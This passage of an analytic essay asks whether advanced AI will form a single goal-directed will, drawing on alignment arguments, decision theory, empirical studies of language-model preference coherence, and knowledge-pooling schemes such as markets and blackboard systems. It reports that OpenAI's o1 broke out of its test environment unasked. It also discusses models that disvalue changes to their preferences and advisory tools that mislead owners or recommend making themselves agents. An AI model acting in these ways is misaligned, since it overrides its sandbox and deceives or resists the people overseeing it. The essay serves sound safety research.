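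One part of the danger depends on how developers score the advice. Suppose plan A would help 100,000 patients but has only a 20% chance of being adopted by the company, while plan B would help 60,000 and has a 90% chance. A tool that maximises the expected results of its advice gives A a score of 20,000 and B a score of 54,000, so it recommends B or raises A's chances by describing it misleadingly. Drexler proposes scoring each plan on the assumption that the client accepts it. A then beats B by 100,000 to 60,000, and there is no reason to mislead people because persuasion doesn't affect either score. Armstrong's main point still holds, because the plan with the highest score could still be to make the tool an agent. The owner would at least see what the plan involved, and could ask for one that used only human staff.

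Armstrong's argument, like Gwern's, is about which design would be most effective. The agent in his plan would have whatever goal the owner asked about, which could be as limited as finding one drug.

### Long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares connects agency with the length of a task. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), he said that the AI of the time was poor at long projects and didn't seem to want anything, and that these were more or less the same fact. He meant "want" in the behavioural sense, as with the blender that goes to fetch apples.

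Soares argues that nobody can write out a complete plan for a long project in advance. A plan covering every outcome of 40 experiments, each with two possible results, would have about 1.1 trillion endings. So something has to look at each result as it comes in and work out the next step towards the same target. He adds that the target need not be the one the developers intended.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed the conclusion. He argued that a system good at working out how to get X may be just as good at working out how to get Y, so its user can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Another reply was that someone could ask the system again after each experiment, so that forty short questions would replace one long plan. A third commenter on *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* distinguished being able to pursue goals from having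 one, since a person can pursue many goals for a while without devoting their life to any of them.

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as the system. A language model that answers one question about the next experiment has no lasting goal. If a program asks it the same kind of question after every result and runs the experiments it suggests, the model and the program together keep returning to one target. Gwern makes a similar point about Google Maps. The route-finder looks like a tool, but Google also experiments on users to increase their use of the product, so the business as a whole has a goal that the route-finder lacks. In the drug search, Soares can therefore be right about the project and Christiano about the model.

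That would make the connection between long tasks and wanting much less alarming, since people could edit the program that holds the goal. Soares's opponents have not shown that the goal will stay in such a program as tasks get longer. One of them predicted that AIs would write good novels without any general tendency to pursue goals, but another commenter pointed out that nobody had said how to measure such a tendency.

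A review posted with the essay, whose fuller title is *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, notes that investors often regret that AIs don't doggedly pursue long-term goals by themselves, while safety researchers are often relieved. Companies are working to please the investors. The reviewer thinks this is a cause for concern but doesn't settle the matter, because an AI could want to finish a long project but want even more to act with integrity.

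### Do task goals grow?

The best reply in favour of a goal-directed agent is that open-ended work keeps producing goals that nobody specified. Karnofsky reports Soares's version of this argument in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, a summary of their exchange in late 2022. They imagined a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 that learns to imitate a researcher called Alice, who studies the artificial neurons inside AI systems. At first Alice is easy to imitate, because when she finishes one neuron she starts on another. Eventually she has decoded them all, and there is no plan for what to do next.

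Soares thinks the model will wander aimlessly at this point, perhaps decoding the first neuron again, unless it has learned the general habits that get people through such moments. These include forming a picture of the whole problem, gaining knowledge that could be useful later, keeping options open and removing obstacles. Good research also involves asking what one is trying to do and why, and an honest answer can change the aim. Soares was about 85% confident that training an AI to do important research would be dangerous for reasons like these. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely, at least with some training methods.

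Simple arithmetic supports part of Soares's case. Suppose it takes a year to build an automated laboratory that doubles the speed of all later work. Building it would lengthen a project with one year of work left to a year and a half, but shorten a project with 20 years left to 11. Drexler's model likewise implies that a system with a bounded task has no reason to gather resources unless they help before the task ends. The longer the task, the more resources can help before it ends, so a narrow goal can lead to a wide range of activity.

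Current systems already set themselves small goals of this kind. *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests, though nobody had asked it to. This happened during a single job, and it isn't evidence that the model had a goal that outlasted the job.

The habits Soares describes could work the same way. Keeping options open is useful for nearly every goal, so a system might do it while working on a kidney drug on Monday and a bridge on Tuesday, without carrying any goal between them. His point about reflection is stronger, because a system that reconsiders its aims as it works and keeps the revised aims for its next job does have something like a standing goal. Whether this happens depends on what the system remembers between jobs and on what training has made permanent. The exchange with Karnofsky describes how it might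 happen, but only as a thought experiment.

### Which claims the argument reaches

The argument solidly supports the selection claim, one of the three that make up the case for a unified will. Finding useful combinations requires choices, and good choices require some standard of what is worth finding. The standard can be as modest as the critic's fixed tests in Gwern's daydreaming proposal, or the prompts that OpenAI gave its mathematics model. If a system with such a standard counts as "goal-directed", the selection claim is very probably true.

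The standing-goal claim has much weaker support. A 20-year project needs a goal that lasts for 20 years, but the goal can be narrow, and it can be written into a company's research plan while a succession of systems do the work. Such a project would lead to one broad and permanent set of goals only if Soares's account of reflection were correct and the people in charge failed to keep each job separate.

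The argument doesn't support the single-agent claim. If ten companies each asked a different tool for the best way to find a different drug, and Armstrong is right about what the tools would recommend, the result would be ten agents.

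## Whether consistent action requires a single set of preferences

Agents with different goals might still end up acting as one if their disagreements harm them enough. This idea comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well, where a system is called coherent if it avoids patterns of choice that make it lose by its own standards. The argument is that any coherent system, whether it is one machine or a thousand, must behave as though it had a single utility function.

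### The money pump

Suppose a drug company's AI prefers compound A to compound B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap any compound for one it prefers. It starts with C. A trader offers to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, charging £1 each time. The AI accepts every offer. It now has C again and is £3 poorer, and a thousand rounds would cost it £3,000. Philosophers call this a money pump.

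A utility function would have prevented the loss. If A has a higher number than B, and B has a higher number than C, then C can't have a higher number than A, so the AI would have refused the third swap.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences a utility function can express. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Their theorem has four axioms:

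1. *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and likewise for any other odds.
4. *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

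An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the lottery the agent prefers.

The proof shows how to find the numbers. We assign a cure for the kidney disease a utility of 1 and a useless drug a utility of 0. We then offer the agent a choice between a drug that is certain to slow the disease and a gamble that produces either the cure or nothing. The agent will refuse the gamble when the chance of a cure is very low and accept it when the chance is very high, and continuity guarantees a break-even point. If that point is a 40% chance of the cure, slowing the disease has a utility of 0.4. By independence, the agent can replace "slows the disease" with that gamble inside any more complicated lottery. Every lottery then reduces to an overall chance of the cure, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher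 chance.

The AI with the three compounds violates transitivity, and philosophers have devised money pumps for violations of the other axioms too. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives the usual inference in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), which is that if a system makes trades and nobody can pump money out of it, it is an expected utility maximiser. Financial markets are extremely hard to exploit, so he wondered what their utility function was. If the inference is right, millions of investors with conflicting aims jointly maximise something, and a large enough network of specialised AI systems would do the same.

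### How little the axioms ask for

Even if the inference is right, it doesn't establish a unified will. Drexler pointed out in 2019 that trivial agents can satisfy the axioms. A program that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies all four. So does a program that assigns a utility of 1 to a correct translation of the current sentence and 0 to everything else, though its only goal is to translate that sentence.

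The axioms also don't require a system to keep the same preferences from one job to the next. If a chatbot helps two rival firms compete for a patent, any money this wastes belongs to the firms. The chatbot can't end up worse off by its own standards, because it has none that last from one job to the next.

### How groups contradict themselves

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose three AI systems choose between any two of the compounds by majority vote. The chemistry system ranks them A, B, C, the genetics system ranks them B, C, A, and the hospital-records system ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the trader could money-pump this group as before. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation to Ramon Llull's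 thirteenth-century work on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox.

Groups can also contradict themselves about facts. The company wants to run a trial only if the compound blocks the enzyme in people (P) and is safe for these patients (Q). It asks the same three systems.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
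| Genetics system | Yes | No | No |
| Hospital-records system | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose several specialised systems vote on whether to start a trial that should go ahead only if P and Q are both true. Each system's answers can be consistent even though the majority accepts P, accepts Q, and rejects "P and Q", a problem known as the discursive dilemma. This gives a lot of power to whoever writes the questions, because a manager can start the trial by asking about P and Q separately or cancel it by asking whether both are true.

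A cleverer voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved an impossibility theorem about groups of two or more members that judge P, Q and "P and Q". No method of combining the members' judgements can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of consistent members.
- It counts all members equally.
- The group's judgement on each proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
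- The group reaches a judgement on every proposition and never contradicts itself.

A group can still be consistent if it gives up one or more of the conditions. It could vote on P and Q separately and then deduce the answer to "P and Q", in which case it would approve the trial even though two of the three systems opposed it. It could accept or reject a proposition only when all members agree, and leave the rest open, or it could adopt the judgments of a single member.

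Specialised systems have a more natural solution. The chemistry system could decide P, the hospital-records system could decide Q, and a simple program could combine their answers. This doesn't give the members equal weight, but there is little reason to weight them equally when they know about different things. The rule for dividing up questions then keeps the group consistent without giving any member authority over all the questions. List and Pettit have argued that groups which keep their judgements consistent can be group agents, with beliefs and goals of their own, but such a rule could also be used for one trial and then dropped.

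### A committee that nobody can pump

Wentworth proposed a similar escape for preferences in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagined a committee that makes a trade only if no member loses by it and at least one member gains. A later post, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives an example in which John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | David | John | Sum |
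|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |

John and David will swap mushroom for pepperoni, since both gain. John would veto swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David would veto swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

Nobody can pump money out of this committee, because the sum goes up with every trade in which no member loses and at least one gains. A cycle of such trades would return the committee to the pizza it started with, and therefore to the same sum, which is impossible if every trade raised it. If the members also care about money, a cycle with fees would lower the sum, which is impossible for the same reason.

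The committee nevertheless has no utility function. A utility function would have to give mushroom and anchovy the same number, because the committee has no preference between them, and likewise for anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have the same number too, but the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom. It doesn't maximise the sum either, because it refuses to switch from anchovy, where the sum is 4, to pepperoni, where the sum is 5.

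The committee violates the completeness axiom. It has no preference between the toppings, but it isn't indifferent either, since an indifferent committee would switch toppings for a penny. This committee would refuse because a penny wouldn't make up for what John loses by eating anchovy.

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that any preferences without cycles, over a finite set of options, are equivalent to those of some committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Markets are an important case. A market's behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which in turn depends on past trades, so two markets with identical prices can later behave differently. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent. The argument covers only choices whose results are certain, and Wentworth called extending it to uncertain ones a wide-open problem.

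If this is right, a network of specialised systems could be impossible to exploit and still have no single set of goals.

### Why the committee might merge anyway

Four years later Wentworth said that Nate Soares had convinced him he was wrong. The committee can't lose money in a cycle, but it does pass up gains. Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and get the chance to swap it for anchovy, and then to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they never get the chance to make the second. They end up with mushroom, although both would prefer pepperoni.

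They could fix this with a contract in which John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. Their joint preferences would then be complete, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both gain depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose that on 20 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 80 evenings they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. Without a contract, David's total utility is 260 and John's is 120. If both give up their vetoes completely, John's total rises to 260 but David's falls to 220, so David won't sign. *Why Not Subagents?* solves this by making the contract partly random. If John still gives up his veto completely but David gives up his with a probability of one in four, they can expect 80 evenings of anchovy, the same as without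 a contract, and 20 of pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's expected total is then 280 and John's is 140, so both are better off.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee has a reason to sign such contracts until its preferences amount to a single utility function. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* describes the disagreement as one between weak and strong efficiency. A system is weakly efficient if nobody can pump it, and strongly efficient if it also never passes up a guaranteed gain. Wentworth's committee is only weakly efficient.

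The argument needs several assumptions, many of which Wentworth and Lorell list. The members have to agree on how likely each offer is, and they have to think ahead when they sign the contract, although in the example they don't think ahead when they trade. Negotiations must not break down. In practice, contracts also cost money, and members may hide what they want in order to get a better deal.

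Most economists deny that real markets have a representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell challenge them by arguing that, if they are right, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts. Financial firms have had a very long time to do so, which suggests that the contracts often cost more to arrange than they would earn. AI systems might write and enforce contracts much more cheaply than people, so this evidence may not apply to them.

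### Thornley's criticism

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that there are any coherence theorems of the kind these arguments rely on. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves that agents who satisfy four axioms maximise expected utility, but it is not about exploitation. Money pumps are supposed to show that agents who violate the axioms can be exploited, but they are arguments rather than theorems, and they depend on assumptions about how an agent will behave.

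Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between compound A and compound B, even with £1 added or subtracted. It might swap A for B and then pay £1 to swap back, leaving it £1 worse off. But it doesn't have to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that it never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent would then keep B, and would lose nothing by its own standards, since it doesn't prefer A minus £1 to B.

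In the comments on *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley extends this to missed gains with his Caprice Rule, under which the agent looks ahead at the whole sequence of trades. If it sees that it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it makes the first trade and ends up with pepperoni, without any contract. An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss the pepperoni, but it won't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

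Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which trades will come up. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery and apply the same rule. Another commenter objected that the rule makes preferences complete over time, because every choice rules out others. Thornley agreed, but said the preferences might take a very long time to become complete, or might never do so.

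The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a deeper objection. Once an agent has B, its chance to keep A is in the past, so it has no reason to reject A minus £1. This may be a good account of what rationality requires, but it is a weaker prediction of what an AI will do, since developers could easily make a system remember the options it has turned down.

Thornley's criticism seems logically right, and it means that an agent can be impossible to exploit without having a single utility function. He accepts that developers or the training process might still give a system complete preferences. One commenter similarly argued that a short-sighted agent losing money in a cycle gets what it prefers at every step, so the pressure to stop has to come from something outside it that penalises the losses. Whether training exerts this pressure is an empirical question.

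### Do models become more coherent as they improve?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues present the best-known evidence that language models have a single set of preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They used the answers to calculate a utility for each outcome, with some random variation, and then checked how well these utilities predicted choices left out of the calculation.

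The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Preference cycles became rarer with size, occurring in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three for the largest models, compared with a quarter for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models tended to give lower utilities to futures in which their preferences had changed, though the study found no sign that they actively resisted such changes.

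When a model always answered "A" regardless of which outcome came first, Mazeika and colleagues counted this as indifference, which probably made the models look more consistent. Counting it this way made the utilities predict other choices better, which is some evidence for it, but an inconsistent model could behave in the same way.

Newer models also give consistent answers to this kind of question. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four subjects, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the remaining choices on average. But it also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. A model can rank outcomes consistently when asked, without working to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

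In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 statements from *Utility Engineering*, arranged seven versions of each from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A sequence passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

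| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano, the smallest | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering improved consistency at every size, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that simply making models bigger gives them a stable set of values.

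Chawla and colleagues tested whether the remaining inconsistency is random variation around a single ranking. They asked seven models with publicly downloadable weights to compare pairs from lists of 50 items. In a task about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. For every model and task, the inconsistencies were too large and too regular for one ranking plus random variation to explain.

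A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. In the runaway-car task, it took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to explain DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices, but only one to explain those of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Chawla and colleagues compare a model to a parliament, since it learned from millions of writers with incompatible values. But it also took nearly five rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about which American cities have more people. City populations have only one correct order, so several rankings can also be a sign of patchy knowledge.

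In other 2026 studies, consistency varied with the subject. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between investment portfolios, and found no cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in 95.7% to 100% of the sets of three it checked. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) used moral dilemmas, and found that no model made transitive choices across all 12 sets of questions. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to judge how much a particular person would value various flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function fitted the answers. Models can therefore be inconsistent even when asked only to represent somebody else's preferences.

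### Random and systematic errors

All of these studies asked models to state preferences or make judgements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead measured how models fail at tasks. An AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make the same mistake every time, whereas one with no stable goal should make different mistakes. They gave models each task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

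error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance.

In the coding tasks, for example, a program either passes a test or fails it. If a model's programs pass a test in 9 runs out of 10, the error is 0.1. The average result is 0.9 instead of 1, so the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01, and the variance is the other 0.09. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.09/0.1 = 90%. If the programs fail every time, the error is 1, all of it is bias, and error-incoherence is zero. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it is also the chance that a second attempt succeeds after a failure.

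Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, coding and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder tasks take longer. But among attempts at the same question, the long ones were still much more incoherent than the short ones, although about equally accurate.

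Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

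*The Hot Mess of AI* also includes a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The ones that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. This is mostly evidence about how people perceive intelligent things, because so few took part and contradictions are easier to notice in a government than in an ant.

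Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support this only moderately. A system with a perfectly stable goal would also score as incoherent if it made random mistakes while pursuing that goal. The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe training had rewarded roughly the right things, so a consistent wrong goal had little chance to show up. They expect bias to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. The models they tested are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

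The findings of *Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* are compatible. A model may rank two outcomes the same way whenever someone asks, and still get a different result each time it spends an hour on a programming task. For long projects, consistent results matter more than consistent rankings, and they don't have to come from a single agent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same science question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, so averaging ten cut it by about nine tenths, but the bias stayed the same. They note that this method is often impractical for an AI that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

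## How knowledge can be combined without a shared goal

Averaging answers helps when every participant is answering the same question. In the kidney-disease search, the chemistry archive and the genetic database hold answers to different questions, so those answers can't be averaged. People with no shared goal can still combine different kinds of knowledge, most familiarly through prices.

### Prices

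In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has. Much of this knowledge is about particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamer is leaving half empty, for example, and a factory manager knows which machine will be idle on Thursday. A central planner would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in the details that matter. Hayek therefore wanted the person on the spot to decide. But that person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek went on to ask how much.

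In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, so tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. People who use tin economise on it without knowing which of these happened. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes, so the people who use those economise too. The effect spreads through industries whose managers may never have heard of the mine.

Suppose a cannery could replace tin with aluminium for an extra £2 per kilogram, while an electronics firm would lose £50 for every kilogram of tin it went without. If the price of tin rises by £5 per kilogram, the cannery switches and the electronics firm keeps buying. The remaining tin goes where it is hardest to replace, although nobody has compared the two firms' needs and each firm only wants to make money.

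Each firm gets a single number, the price, and Hayek thought it remarkable that people need to know so little. He also argued that even a single mind running an economy would have to attach similar numbers to its resources, because it couldn't rethink everything whenever one thing changed. A superintelligence with a single will might therefore use something like prices among its own parts.

A price shows how scarce something is but not why. A doctor could not have learned from the price of fish oil in 1985 that the oil changes the blood in a way that might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. Making that connection required knowing the research on both fish oil and Raynaud's. A market can encourage people to look for such connections by rewarding whoever finds them, but a single participant still has to put the findings together. Hayek conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might be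 best placed to bring together the best scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose the experts. His case against central planning rests on knowledge of local circumstances, so it doesn't settle whether one system could do science better than many.

### Markets in beliefs

A market can carry more than scarcity if people trade in claims about the world. Ordinary betting markets already do this fairly well. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, cites markets inside Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight, and election markets that were more accurate than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. But an ordinary bet needs two people who will take opposite sides. Under Hanson's market scoring rule, one person can trade alone. Anyone may change the current probability,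 and a formula fixes what the change will earn once the answer is known:

payment = *b* × ln(new probability ÷ previous probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurs. The number *b* sets the size of the stakes. A patron who wants to know the answer funds the market.

Suppose *b* is £100 and the question is whether a compound will slow the kidney disease in a trial. The probability starts at 50%, or even odds. A chemist has evidence that is three times as likely if the compound works as if it doesn't, so the chemist moves the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A geneticist has separate evidence of the same strength and moves the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

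| | Change in probability | If the compound works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 50% to 75% | gains £40.55 | loses £69.31 |
| Geneticist | 75% to 90% | gains £18.23 | loses £91.63 |
| Patron | | pays £58.78 | receives £160.94 |

Either trader alone would have estimated 75%, but the market reaches 90% because the geneticist can build on the chemist's evidence without seeing it. If the chance of success is 90%, the geneticist can expect to make about £7.25 by moving the market there from 75%. Exaggerating by moving it to 99% would gain £27.76 on success but lose £321.89 on failure, an expected loss of about £7.20. Neither trader has to care about kidney patients, and they could work for rival companies. The patron can't lose more than £69.31 however many people trade, because the total payment depends only on the first and last probabilities.

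The geneticist does have to know that the two pieces of evidence are separate. If both traders had read the same article, the right answer would still be 75%, and the geneticist could not tell this from the number on the screen.

This kind of market can sometimes combine parts of an idea that different people hold, which a price for tin can't do, because Hanson's version also takes bets on one event given another. Suppose the market gives a 10% chance that the compound blocks an enzyme, and a 5% chance that it slows the disease if it blocks the enzyme. The chance of both is then 0.5%. The chemist, who knows only about the enzyme, raises the first number to 90%. The geneticist, who knows only that people without the enzyme rarely fall ill, raises the second to 60%. The market now implies a 54% chance of both, although no trader knew both facts. Hanson proved that under the logarithmic rule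 a bet on A given B doesn't change the probability of B, so the geneticist's bet leaves the chemist's 90% unchanged.

However, somebody had to include the enzyme in the questions. In Swanson's scattered literatures, nobody had thought to ask about the link between the two topics. Listing every possible link doesn't solve this, because even 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers. The patron pays no more to cover all the combinations than to cover the 30 questions separately, but calculating the new probabilities after each bet can take an impractical amount of computation.

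The patron also has to decide what an answer is worth. The essay *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that the subsidy parameter, *b*, should reflect how important a question is, so that traders put the right amount of effort into answering it. That importance depends on what the patron wants to do with the answer, so it can't be inferred from the bets.

### A market that learns logic

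Traders in a market can be computer programs that don't understand what they are trading. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each trader is a program with its own fixed strategy. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A separate program settles the bets by slowly proving theorems.

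Each day the algorithm does the following:

1. It admits one more program from an endless list that contains every reasonably fast trading strategy.
2. It limits each program's budget, so that none can run up unlimited losses, and gives less weight to programs further down the list.
3. It adds up all the programs' trades and searches for prices at which the combined trade would gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out.
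4. It adopts those prices as its probabilities for the day.

"Almost nothing" means at most 50 cents on the first day and 25 cents on the second, with the limit halving each day after that, so the combined trade never gains more than $1 in total. No program can make unlimited profits at limited risk, because the combination includes a fixed share of every program's trades and would then make unlimited profits too. The prices in step 3 always exist because the rules require each program to change its orders gradually as prices change.

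Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this makes the market's probabilities fully consistent in the limit. Suppose the market priced a statement at 60 cents and its negation at 30 cents. A program could buy both for 90 cents and be certain of receiving $1, without interpreting the statement. If the gap never closed, a program that kept exploiting it would make unlimited profits, which the design rules out. The market also learns patterns long before it can check them. For instance, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular very distant digit of π is a 7.

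The logical inductor therefore combines the knowledge of many narrow traders into coherent beliefs, and it has no preferences. The previous section's arguments about exploitation concerned a system's preferences. A similar argument applies here to a system's beliefs, but it doesn't imply that the system has a goal.

The design is useless in practice, as its inventors acknowledge. It runs extremely slowly, and there is no computable formula for how long it will take to become confident of a given theorem. Users also can't make it concentrate on a problem they care about, such as Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another algorithm might one day consult a logical inductor and decide where to spend the computation. That algorithm would then choose what to think about, as a patron chooses the questions and stakes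 in Hanson's market. This supports the claim that combining knowledge efficiently takes goal-directed selection, since the inductor does without such selection only by trying every possible strategy.

### Shared workspaces

Specialists can also exchange partial conclusions instead of numbers. The classic example is Hearsay-II, a program with a vocabulary of 1,011 words that Carnegie Mellon University completed in 1976 to understand spoken questions about computer science articles. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe how it divided the work among independent programs, each with one kind of knowledge, such as syllables or grammar. Each program monitored a shared database, called the blackboard, for a particular kind of entry and responded by adding or changing an entry. The programs never called one another directly.

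For the spoken question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", one program cut the sound into segments and posted them. Another used the segments to post likely kinds of syllable. These triggered a third, which typically posted about 50 candidate words for each syllable position. Other programs joined the most promising words into phrases, predicted which words could come before or after, and checked the predictions against the sound. Every entry had a credibility rating. Guesses about grammar could therefore correct guesses about sound, even though no program contained knowledge of both.

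At any moment many programs had something to contribute, and running all of them would have taken far too long, so a scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the one it rated highest. In one experiment, Hearsay-II got at least one word wrong in 29% of the test sentences with this ordering and in 48% without it, and the ordered version took less than half the computing time. But the ordering depended on how accurately the system rated its guesses. A correct word ranked between fourth and fifth on average, against about 20 wrong ones. Pursuing the best-rated guesses at the word level or below did more harm than good, so the researchers had to run those early stages in a fixed order.

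A rival system at the same university, HARPY, had no more of a will than Hearsay-II, but it combined nearly all its knowledge in advance. Building its single network of 15,000 points, which contained every sentence it could recognise, took 13 hours of computing. HARPY then searched the network for the path that best matched the sound. In the project's final tests, HARPY misunderstood 5% of sentences, while Hearsay-II misunderstood 9% in one test and 26% in another. For a small task that never changed, a single store of knowledge was more accurate than an exchange between specialists, although adding new kinds of knowledge to HARPY was difficult.

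Developers have recently revived blackboards for language models, as *ARIADNE* (2026) recounts. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025), Salemi, Parmar and colleagues gave each helper agent its own group of data files. A main agent posts a request on the blackboard, and any helper that judges its data relevant volunteers an answer, so the main agent doesn't have to know which helper has which data. On three sets of data-science problems, this raised the success rate by 13% to 57% relative to the best alternative. However, the helpers can't see one another's answers, so the main agent, which also holds the overall task, has to combine them.

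The psychologist Bernard Baars used the blackboard idea in the 1980s to explain human consciousness. According to his global workspace theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously and in parallel in the brain. They compete to put information into a workspace that can hold very little at once, and whatever gets in is broadcast to all the other processes. Someone at a noisy party who hears their own name can immediately turn round, remember the speaker and reply, because the sound has reached the processes for movement, memory and speech at the same time. The weakness of such a system is that the workspace is so small that a fact may never get in, and so may never reach the one process that could have used it.

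### Whether the broadcast rule is a will in disguise

Hearsay-II had something like a common purpose. Its scheduler ranked actions by how much they would help with what Erman and colleagues call the "overall system goal" of recognising the utterance. But this goal applied to one sentence at a time, and only the scheduler used it. The syllable program processed every sound in the same way, and the researchers could change the ranking without rewriting any of the specialist programs. In the blackboard system of *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), a language model similarly picks which agents act next according to the current question.

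A broadcast rule doesn't even need a task goal. In Baars's theory, a loud bang can enter the workspace regardless of what the person was trying to do.

Still, a broadcast rule could amount to a will. A general system might use one rule for years to decide everything it attends to and does, and that rule might always favour whatever will most increase one company's profits. The system would then have a unified will, located in a small scheduler, even if its specialists were as narrow as the syllable program. Whether a system has a will therefore depends on what the rule favours, how much it controls and how long it stays in force, not on the number of specialists.

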